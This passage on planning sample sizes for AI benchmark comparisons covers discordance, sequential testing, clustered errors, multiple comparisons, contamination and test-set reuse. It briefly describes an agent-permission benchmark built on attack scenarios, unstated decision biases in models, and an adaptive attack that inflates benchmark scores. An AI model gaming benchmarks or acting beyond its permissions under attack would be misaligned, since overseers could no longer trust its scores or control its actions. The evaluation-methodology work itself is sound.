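The discordance rate depends on both models in a comparison, so replacing one can change it completely. Kotawala lists the disagreements between neighbours in the top ten of a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions. The third and fourth models, whose names suggest they are variants from one family, disagreed on 52 questions, or 0.4%. The sixth and seventh disagreed on 2,888, or 24%. In each pair, the two models' accuracies differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. With this many questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.17 points for the first pair and 1.25 for the second.

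Randomness in the answers also creates disagreement. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias audits for clinical AI agents, separates this part from the real effect. If one model gets a question right with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and their answers are independent, the chance that exactly one is right is:

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

Together, the first two terms are the rate at which a model disagrees with itself across two runs on the same question, averaged over the two models. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the models disagree with each other half the time, and this self-disagreement accounts for 49 of those 50 percentage points. A researcher can measure the old model's share by running it twice, but can't measure the new model's share before it is trained.

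The variance between runs is no easier to borrow from earlier experiments. The standard deviations in the language model experiments described earlier ranged from under 0.5 points to more than 4, and a new training method may be less stable than the one it replaces. Lenth also warns against borrowing the wrong variance. A manufacturer might report that repeated readings on one person have a standard deviation of 2.5 mmHg. Using that figure instead of 20 would make the trial 64 times too small, because it leaves out the differences between people. A machine learning team makes the same mistake if it tests one trained model several times and uses that spread to plan the number of training runs.

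### What a wrong guess costs

For a 2-point gap, the paired formula gives about 970 items at a discordance rate of 5%, 1,950 at 10% and 3,920 at 20%. Suppose that a team assumes 10% and collects 1,955 items. Its actual power depends on the true values:

| True gap | Discordance 5% | Discordance 10% | Discordance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| 2 points | 98% | 80% | 51% |
| 3 points | over 99% | 99% | 84% |

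An error in the gap is the more expensive one, because the formula squares the gap but not the discordance rate.

### Numbers from earlier results

Card and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the gap and the discordance rate. The most direct is to compare the two models on validation data, the examples set aside for checking a model during development. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, they compared every pair of models on the leaderboard. The gaps and the agreement rates on validation data each correlated at 0.99 with those on the test data.

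That figure is less reassuring for two models that perform similarly, because the leaderboard pairs include models that are far apart. Large gaps can produce a high correlation even if small ones transfer badly. With 1,000 validation items, a gap of 2 points and a discordance rate of 10%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from almost zero to almost 4 points, so the test could need anywhere from about 500 items to far more than anyone could collect. The interval for the discordance rate is only about 8% to 12%. Validation data therefore give a useful estimate of the noise but a poor estimate of a small gap. They also help only after both models exist, and they mislead if the developers have tuned a model on them.

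Card and colleagues suggest using past progress to estimate the inputs for a model that does not exist yet. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons, 57 of which claimed an improvement, from 14 papers on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. A regression on the baseline's accuracy and the task explained 69% of the variation in the size of the gains, and a similar regression for SQuAD 2.0 explained 67%. Regressions for agreement between models fit better, with R² of 0.97 and 0.94, but they take the accuracy gap as an input, so a wrong gap also distorts the predicted agreement. Accuracy and gap also can't capture whether two models share an ancestor. Kotawala's two pairs had nearly the same gap but differed more than fiftyfold in discordance. Past gains are also likely to overstate future ones, because published improvements tend to be exaggerated.

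When there are no past results, Card and colleagues use a default assumption about agreement. It gave detectable gaps very close to those from the regressions.

Old results do better at predicting how precise a score will be. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) predicts the precision of a planned evaluation from existing answers. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, three earlier submissions were enough for a median error of 1%. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, the prediction error ranged from −38% to +20% with a pilot of six questions, and from −12% to +16% with 15 to 24. This method estimates the noise but not the gap.

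Clinical researchers can also measure the discordance rate during the trial. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) simulates trials in which investigators count the discordant pairs at an interim point, without learning which treatment they favour, and then set the remaining sample size. Power stayed at about 84% whether the discordance rate was 17.5%, 20% or 30%. Reviewing after only 15 patients led to an average total of 96 patients, compared with 79 when the review came after 60, because the early estimate was uncertain.

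Benchmark users could easily do the same. A researcher runs both models on the first few hundred items, has a script report only the number of disagreements, and calculates how many more items she needs. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, however many there are, so checking the count does not raise the false positive rate. She must not see the two scores, because they would reveal the gap between the models.

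### How badly a small pilot can mislead

The usual advice is to estimate the variance between runs from a pilot, but Colas and colleagues show that five seeds can give a poor estimate. The standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and individual estimates are often much further off. An estimate 40% too low is only one standard deviation below the average estimate. For a true effect of 0.9 standard deviations, a researcher who makes this error for both algorithms will choose 7 runs per algorithm instead of the 17 she needs, and her power will be about 48% instead of 80%.

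An error this large occurs in about 16% of five-run pilots of a single algorithm. It is rarer for two algorithms together: the pooled estimate from five runs of each is that low about 6% of the time. But smaller errors matter too, because the required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimated requirement falls in these ranges in 80% of pilots:

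| Pilot runs used to estimate σ | Estimated requirement, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27% to 194% |
| 10 | 46% to 163% |
| 20 | 61% to 143% |

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final sample size larger than the formula gives. In their example, the pilot would be bigger than the 17-run study it was meant to plan. The advice suits experiments that take minutes. For a language model, it is more realistic to reuse old runs of similar methods and to calculate the sample size for a pessimistic estimate of σ as well as the best guess.

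Pilots of AI judges carry the same risk. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overstate how well the judge predicts human ratings, which leaves the final study with too few human ratings. Under the formula for combining human ratings with AI scores, 80 human ratings give the same precision as 200 without the judge if the judge's r² with human ratings is 0.6 and it scores a very large number of items. If r² is really 0.4, the study needs 120.

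### The gain worth having and the gain expected

Researchers often plan for the gain they hope to see. Lenth first asks his clients for that gain, but treats it as an upper limit on the effect size to plan for, because few people start a study expecting a result too small to matter. He then asks whether an effect half as large would still be of interest.

The smallest gain worth having depends on the users, so a team can know it before training anything. A company whose new model costs more to run can work out how many extra correct answers would pay for the difference. Suppose it needs a gain of 1 point, while the developers expect 3. At a discordance rate of 10%, a test planned for 3 points needs 865 items, but it has only 15% power to detect a gain of 1 point. Planning for 1 point takes 7,842 items. The expected gain still helps a team decide whether to run the study at all. If a team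 expects a gain of half a point and nothing under 2 points would matter, it would do better to improve the method than to run a larger test.

Some researchers refuse to name the smallest gain that would matter to them, but no finite sample can reliably detect every gain, however small. Lenth lists "Any difference at all would be important" among the replies a statistician can expect. Leaderboards encourage this view because any lead changes the ranking.

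Cohen's labels, such as "a medium effect", give a sample size without requiring a gap or a variance. Lenth rejects them as targets because, as with the blood pressure trials, the label fixes the sample size however precise the measurement is. For training runs, a medium effect (d = 0.5) always means 64 runs per method. Those runs can detect a gain of 0.25 points if the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, but only a gain of 2.2 points if it is 4.4.

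### Power computed after the experiment

Another temptation is to wait for the results and enter the observed gap into the power formula. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting finished experiments. They prove that this "observed power" is only the p-value on another scale. If the observed gap is z standard errors from zero and the true gap is assumed to be equal to it, the chance that a repeat would be significant is the area of a normal curve centred on z that lies beyond 1.96. Nothing else enters the calculation:

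| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

At p = 0.05, the curve is centred exactly on the significance threshold, so half of it lies beyond and observed power is about 50%. A non-significant result in this test always has observed power below that, so citing low observed power to explain the result adds no information.

People who use observed power also argue that a non-significant result with relatively high power is good evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey point out that this is backwards, because higher observed power means a smaller p-value and so stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. The argument also fails when power is calculated for an important effect instead of the observed one. In their example, the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1.03, just short of significance. The argument would rule out an effect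 of 4 because the study had 97% power to detect it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, which includes 4. They recommend reporting that interval or running an equivalence test.

*The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (Replication Index, 2026) criticizes researchers for trusting power calculated before an experiment but distrusting power calculated afterward, although both can rest on doubtful effect sizes. The criticism is fair for plans that assume a hoped-for gain, but it does not make observed power informative about the experiment that produced it.

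Kotawala's leaderboard analysis shows a limited legitimate use for power calculations based on an observed gap. For two models with a gap of 0.46 points and p = 0.049, he calculates that the benchmark would need 20,255 items to detect a gap that size reliably, about twice the 10,042 it has. Any result near p = 0.05 gives the same ratio, because (2.80/1.96)² is about 2. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio adds no information to the p-value, and offers it as a guide to benchmark size.

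### Planned looks at the data

Sequential testing relies less on guesses because the data determine when the study ends. A large gap shows up early, so the researcher collects the full sample only if the gap is small.

An experimenter can't rely on an ordinary test applied after each batch. If two models are equally good and she checks for |z| > 1.96 after each fifth of the data, she will declare a difference about 14% of the time. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and looked at the results 200 times. Ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs.

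Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, use stricter thresholds to compensate:

1. Fix the maximum sample and the times of the looks, for example after each fifth of the items.
2. Set a threshold for each look so that the chance of ever crossing one by luck is 5% in total.
3. At each look, calculate z from all the data so far, and stop if it is beyond the threshold.
4. Otherwise collect the next batch. If z has not crossed a threshold by the last look, the result is not significant.

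Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. For a 2-point gap, a discordance rate of 10% and 80% power, the two designs compare as follows:

| Look | Pocock: items so far | Threshold for z | O'Brien–Fleming: items so far | Threshold for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 481 | 2.41 | 402 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 961 | 2.41 | 804 | 3.23 |
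| 3 | 1,442 | 2.41 | 1,206 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1,922 | 2.41 | 1,608 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2,403 | 2.41 | 2,010 | 2.04 |

The maximum sample size is 23% above the fixed design's 1,955 items under Pocock's rule and 3% above it under O'Brien–Fleming. If the true gap is 2 points, both designs use about a fifth fewer items on average than the fixed design. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) also optimises when the looks take place. With six analyses, the average sample falls by 23% at 80% power and by 33% at 90%.

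These savings depend on there being an effect to find. Without one, the study usually runs to its maximum sample size unless it also has a rule for giving up when success looks unlikely. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) applied both kinds of rule to past animal experiments, in which only 28% of the results were significant. O'Brien–Fleming looks alone cut the average sample from 22.5 animals to 21.4, and adding a rule for giving up cut it to 18.2.

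### Tests that allow a look at any time

A group-sequential design still needs a maximum sample and a plan for the looks. Anytime-valid tests need neither. They work like a series of bets on one model outscoring the other. The researcher starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on model A for each item:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (A's score − B's score))

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital does not grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the capital after every item, stop as soon as it reaches that threshold, and declare A better with a false positive rate of at most 5%. For a maximum false positive rate of α, the threshold is 1/α times the starting value.

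Suppose that A wins 60% of the disagreements. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The capital then takes about 150 disagreements on average to reach 20, which is close to the number that a one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs. But we can choose 0.2 as the best stake only because we know A's share of wins here. With λ = 0.5, the capital would tend to shrink even though A is better. Khosravi and Huo therefore average the capital of five gamblers with stakes from 0.03 to 0.5.

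Kotawala's version of the test averages over many possible win rates and lets a researcher continue indefinitely. Both features increase the number of items needed, and in his simulations the test needed 1.84 to 2.32 times as many on average as the fixed design. A researcher who can set a maximum number of items in advance is better off with a group-sequential test.

### Sequential tests on robots and language models

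Robot researchers have a strong reason to stop early, because someone has to reset the scene after each trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced a sequential test called STEP, which needs a maximum number of trials set in advance and spreads the 5% risk of a false positive evenly over them. In one experiment, a robot folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials with an early version of its control program and in 92% with a later one. STEP and two rival sequential tests needed 17 to 23 trials per version to find the difference. A fixed one-sided test planned with those success rates would have needed about 16, so the sequential tests came close to that number without needing the success rates in advance.

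Two closer comparisons, 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, remained undecided after 100 trials per program. This is expected, since the formula gives about 350 trials per program for a 9-point gap at that level. When the maximum was 500 trials, the anytime-valid test also had clearly less power than STEP for 10-point gaps.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, applied several sequential tests to recorded trials from an earlier robot study. With results scored as success or failure, the tests saved 25% to 35% of the trials in simulation and 16% to 25% on real robots. Giving partial credit for completed subtasks raised the savings to about 70% in simulation and 45% on real robots. On one fruit-handling task, the trials required per program fell from 40 or more to 10. The percentages are relative to the earlier study's 200 simulated and 50 real trials per task,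 and would differ for another starting point. The gain from partial credit is more general, because a finer score gives more information per trial.

Sequential testing suits trained language models well because they answer quickly and the test items already exist. With Khosravi and Huo's method, a researcher can stop testing a model as soon as the data settle a question about it, such as whether it is in the top three. The researcher must first put the items in random order, because stopping early on a benchmark sorted by subject would test the model only on the first subjects. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) cautions that telling two close models apart may still take nearly the whole benchmark.

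Training runs benefit much less, because teams often launch them in parallel and there are too few for the evidence to build up. If a researcher bets only on which method wins each pair of runs, the capital can at most double each time. With everything staked, reaching 20 takes five wins in a row, and a single loss ends the test. With half staked, it takes eight wins in a row. With the three seeds common in reinforcement learning on language models, the capital cannot exceed 8.

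## What happens when test items are few, related or compared many times?

The formulas for test items assume that there are enough items for the normal approximation to be accurate, that the items are independent, that the researcher runs a single test, and that no model has seen the items before. If any of the first three assumptions fails, a study usually needs more items than the formula gives. If a model has already seen the items, adding more of them does not fix the problem.

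### Why the normal curve fails on small benchmarks

Advanced benchmarks are often small because items that only experts can write are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and AIME, with 15 maths problems. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a normal curve.

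When a test has few right-or-wrong items, the score can take only a few values, and the researcher has to estimate its standard error from the score itself, as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n items. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero, which would mean that its true accuracy is known exactly. If it gets 17 to 19 right, the usual 95% interval extends above 100%.

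Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It considers every possible true accuracy, calculates the standard error that belongs to that accuracy, and keeps the values that the observed score does not contradict:

| Right answers out of 20 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

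Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for each. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

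The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand, both performed well. The simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the distribution that interval assumes. The Wilson interval did not have this advantage, so its result is more convincing. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the usual interval.

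The sample size above which the normal approximation is safe depends on the case. For McNemar's test, the number of disagreements between the two models matters more than the number of items.

### What 45 scenarios can detect

The exact version of McNemar's test avoids the approximation by adding up the coin-toss probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. As with paired training runs, five disagreements cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, because even a 5–0 split has p = 0.0625.

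*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this test on a benchmark that checks whether AI agents respect limits on what a user may do. Each item is a pair of scenarios with the same request but different background information, such as whether the system has verified the author of a memo. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other, and it passes only if it gets both right. The benchmark has 45 pairs for each of three kinds of attack. For each of ten models, the paper compares the pass rate with and without the background information in the prompt.

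In one comparison of 45 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed eight pairs only when it saw a list of permissions and one pair only when it did not, a gain of 15.6 points (p = 0.039). With nine disagreements, a significant result needs at least eight on one side. To have an 80% chance of that, each disagreement must have about a 91% chance of favoring the list, which means a gain of (0.907 − 0.093) × 9/45, or 16.3 points. Across the comparisons where significance was possible, the gain detectable with 80% power ranged from 12.4 points with six disagreements to 35.5 points with 31.

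These figures assume a known number of disagreements, but that number is not known when the study is planned. If the true disagreement rate is 6 in 45, a repeat of the study would produce five or fewer disagreements about 43% of the time, too few for the test to reach significance. Allowing for this variation, the power to detect a gain of 12.4 points is about 46%, not 80%.

The benchmark is large enough for its main question. Labels that identify the source of a document raised the average pass rate on one kind of attack from 6.2% to 49.6%, and the gain was significant for nine of the ten models. But the benchmark is too small for finer comparisons. One model, MiMo v2.5 Pro, scored 15.6 points lower with both kinds of background information than with source labels alone. This difference of seven pairs would be significant only if the two conditions disagreed on nine pairs or fewer. By the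 paired formula, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 150 pairs when the conditions disagree on 20% of them.

### The formula is least reliable when its answer is small

A large effect needs few items, so the normal approximation is at its worst just when the formula promises a cheap study. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, measured this for audits that look for contamination, the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. An audit of this kind compares the model's behaviour on suspect items, such as how well it predicts their text, with its behaviour on items it has not seen. The textbook formula for a one-sided test with 80% power is:

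number of items = (2.486/(s × e))²

Here s is the share of items that the model saw in training, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If s is 0.2 and e is 4.6, the formula gives eight items.

In the first three trials that met the study's validity checks, the formula gave sample sizes of between 8 and 42 items. Power should have been 80% but was 67%, 56% and 62%. In a larger series, the formula's sample was too small in all nine settings, and power ranged from 1% to 74%. In the median setting, the sample was 59% of the size the audit required.

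Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Part of it is probably chance in which items were sampled. If the model saw a fifth of the benchmark, a random sample of eight items would include none of the seen ones 17% of the time. Their permutation test was also too strict in the first trials, with a false positive rate of at most 1.3% instead of the intended 5%.

Simulating the actual test on calibration data fixed most of the problem. In eight of the nine settings, the simulated plans had 79% to 92% power. In the ninth, the planner returned no sample size, while the formula had prescribed 22 items, which gave the audit 1% power.

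### Questions that belong together

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the text will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the correlated-average formula applies and the ordinary standard error is too small. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which works with whole groups of questions:

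SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²)

A deviation is the score on one question minus the model's average score. If the questions in a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel before the sum is squared, but if the model gets the whole group right or wrong together, the deviations add up and the group's contribution is large.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading-comprehension tests, and MGSM consists of school maths questions in many languages. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of independent items, dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective number:

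| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is less informative about a model's overall score.

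These ratios apply to the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, the ratio is often smaller because part of the shared error cancels. The researcher should therefore calculate the clustered standard error from the per-question differences and, when planning, multiply the number of items by the design effect of those differences. If that design effect were as large as the 9.3 for DROP scores, the 1,955 items needed to detect a 2-point gap would become about 18,200, nearly twice the size of the benchmark. Miller advises estimating the inputs from whole groups, because a sample of scattered questions loses the correlation within groups.

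Questions generated from templates can be nearly identical. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.90. Its questions therefore give about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

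A team with a fixed budget gains precision by spreading its items over more sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* shows this with GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many versions of a problem. One small model answered 100 problems, chosen in four ways:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 |
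| 20 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 |

The design effect underestimates this increase. With a correlation of 0.74, ten problems per template should multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, but the measured factor on separate data was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The most spread-out sample, with 100 templates, uses up a large part of this benchmark's limited pool, so it varies less than the formula predicts. A version that accounts for pool size predicted 3.49.

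Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few groups, because the number of groups now serves as the sample size. In the same study, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, intervals from resampling the tasks' code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

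The correlation then has to be estimated from other data. Using an estimate from earlier results to widen the ordinary interval raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were unreliable in small simulated benchmarks, where only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage.

### Many comparisons

A 5% false positive rate applies to a single test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which form six pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. In simulation it was about 19%, because the pairs share models and questions, so their false positives tend to occur together.

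The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For 100 tests, each has to reach p < 0.0005. The z for 1 − α/2 rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and the planning constant becomes (3.48 + 0.84)², or about 18.7 instead of 7.85. The table shows what this does to the number of items for a 2-point gap at a discordance rate of 10%:

| Tests | Planning constant (C) | Increase | Items for a 2-point gap |
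|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85 | – | 1,955 |
| 6 | 12.1 | 1.5 times | about 3,020 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 1.7 times | about 3,310 |
| 40 | 16.6 | 2.1 times | about 4,120 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 2.4 times | about 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 3.1 times | about 5,970 |

The first few extra tests cost the most. Going from 100 tests to 1,000 adds only 28% to the items needed.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had to plan for this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for attributes, such as an applicant's gender, that change a language model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason. Another model read 30 job, loan or university applications and proposed attributes. The researchers then produced two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and ran McNemar's test on the decisions.

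Each run tested 30 to 190 attributes, so the Bonferroni threshold for a single attribute ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0003. With 1,600 pairs and a discordance rate of 20%, the smallest detectable shift in acceptance rates is 3.1 points at α = 0.05 and 4.6 points at α = 0.001. The study used 766 to 2,500 pairs, and the researchers estimated its typical detectable effect at 4 to 5 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 points. That is below the stated detectable effect, partly because the model often reversed its decision on far fewer than 20% of the pairs. With 2,500 pairs and reversals on 5% of them, the detectable effect is 1.8 points. They acknowledge that they probably missed smaller biases, and they call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict threshold removes borderline results. That reasoning holds for the number of biases but not for their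 sizes, because an estimate that passes a strict threshold is more likely to be too high than too low, as in the simulated small studies that exaggerated the true gap.

They report that only 67% of the 52 biases have a 95% interval that excludes zero, which is odd for results that had passed a much stricter test. This is probably because their interval method is designed for two separate groups and ignores the pairing.

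### Less strict corrections

Bonferroni corrects every test as if no effect were real, and Holm's method relaxes this assumption step by step. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026). Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for the final analysis. The gain is small when few effects are real. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests bias audits on data with planted effects, the two methods flagged almost the same cases.

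The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the findings, usually to 5%. For m tests, it finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares the i smallest p-values significant. If 20 of 100 tested effects are real and each has 80% power, the method would find about 16 of them and fewer than one false one, with a threshold of about 0.0083 per test. The planning constant is then 12.1, so the study needs 1.5 times as many items as a single test, compared with 2.4 times under a Bonferroni correction. If only one effect is real, the method saves almost no items relative to Bonferroni.

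*Incoherent Values?* (2026) notes that the 5% is an average over many studies, so a particular list of findings can contain a larger share of false ones. In the *LLM GerryMandering* tests, Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni, but a much larger share of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits a first screening, after which the researcher tests the remaining findings on new items. Holm suits a claim that must be made without a follow-up test.

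Running fewer tests loses less statistical power than correcting for many. Kotawala recommends choosing the family of comparisons, the set that will be corrected together, before seeing any p-values. A leaderboard of ten models has nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and 45 between all pairs. *evalci* (2026) points out that the family has to include every comparison the researcher ran, including any left out of the paper. It corrected for all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU, although it highlighted only the eight neighbouring pairs. Three of those eight gaps were not significant after the correction.

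### Leaked test items

More items reduce random error but not bias. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, but 10% of a benchmark leaked into its training data and it memorised those answers. Its expected score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100%, or 73%. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points and the 95% interval still includes 70%. With 100,000 questions from the same source, the interval runs from 72.7% to 73.3% and excludes 70%. A comparison with an equally good model that never saw the questions would then falsely show a highly significant difference.

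An audit that finds no leak is weak evidence that none exists unless the audit's power is known. Shihab and colleagues added 200 reading-comprehension questions to the training data of a small language model, four copies of each. Exact copies shifted the model's behaviour by 1.0 on their standardised scale, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with scrambled word order by 0.4. When only the answers were added, the audit could not distinguish the model from one trained without any leaked material. They also tested a method that puts a guaranteed lower limit on the leaked share. It would have needed between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group to confirm a leak of 10% to 20%, so at ordinary audit sizes the limit was always zero.

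### Test sets that researchers use again and again

A benchmark can mislead even if no model trained on it, because developers keep the versions that score well. If 100 variants all have a true accuracy of 70% and make unrelated errors, the best score among them on 1,000 questions will be about 3.6 points too high by chance. Variants of one model make similar errors, which reduces this excess. With a correlation of 0.9 between their scores on each question, it falls to about 1.1 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity as one explanation for why reused benchmarks have remained reliable.

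In theory, the error from reusing a test set can be much larger when each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. For k models chosen in advance and n test items, the error grows roughly as √((log k)/n). If the developer adapts to each score, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives √(k/n) as the gain a deliberate attack can reach. Ignoring constants, 100 models and 10,000 items give about 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. The attacker can submit random answers, keep the sets that beat chance, and combine them by majority vote, which raises the score without any skill at the task.

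Image benchmarks show much less damage than this. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to small differences between the old and new images. Models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. A similar exercise with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, found no overfitting, and a study of classification competitions on the website Kaggle found no significant overfitting.

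This is good evidence that reuse left the rankings of image classifiers largely intact. It applies less well to language models, whose benchmarks often report many separate scores and so give developers more to adapt to. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of items needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Another common explanation for the image results is that developers respond only to clear improvements. The paper's simple simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks give reason to doubt that this is enough protection. The paper leaves open whether ordinary development does similar harm.

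The reliable fix for both leaks and reuse is to test on new items that no model has trained on and no developer has tuned against. The usual formulas then apply, so confirming a 2-point gap at a discordance rate of 10% takes 1,955 new items. Mixing these into the old benchmark would reduce the bias but not remove it. If a tenth of 10,000 old items had leaked, adding 1,955 clean ones would lower the leaked share only to 8.4%.

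## Were published comparisons large enough to detect the gains they reported?

Published comparisons that reported small gains were often not large enough to detect them reliably. Since 2020, several research groups have collected published results and compared the reported gains with the smallest gain each test could reliably detect. This calculation needs item-by-item answers, which papers seldom include, so most of the surveys estimated how often two models disagree, and their totals depend on that estimate.

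### Language tasks and human ratings

GLUE, the group of language-understanding tasks, was a standard test for language models around 2019. Card and colleagues took 57 claims of a new best result from 14 papers and averaged the claimed gains for each task. They then estimated the smallest gain that each test set could detect against the best model of May 2020, and forecast the next gain from past trends. Gains are in percentage points:

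| Task | Test items | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain | Power if the claimed gain is real | Forecast for the next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 19% | 0.03 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 35% | 0.18 |
| RTE (does a text imply a statement?) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | over 99% | 1.11 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | over 99% | 0.69 |
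| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | over 99% | 0.08 |

Detecting the average claimed gain on MRPC with 80% power would take about 11,400 items, 6.6 times as many as it has. The average claimed gains include large early jumps over weak baselines, so they overstate the gain to expect from a later model. QNLI is the only one of the five tasks whose forecast gain exceeds its detectable gain.

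Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test data, so Card and colleagues used all the other comparisons to predict each claim's likely gain and the disagreement between its models. They estimated that 46% of the claims had at least 80% power and 51% would have been significant, but only 37% met both conditions. The share of reported gains that reached the detectable gain depended on the assumed disagreement. It was 37% with the predicted disagreement, 27% under more pessimistic assumptions, and 78% under more generous ones.

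For the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, Card and colleagues had the actual agreement rates between submissions. Based on the validation data, only 19 of 143 submissions had 80% power to show an improvement on the previous record, and 14 of those 19 showed a significant improvement on the test data. Only three of the other 124 did, and a newer submission beat each of those three within five days.

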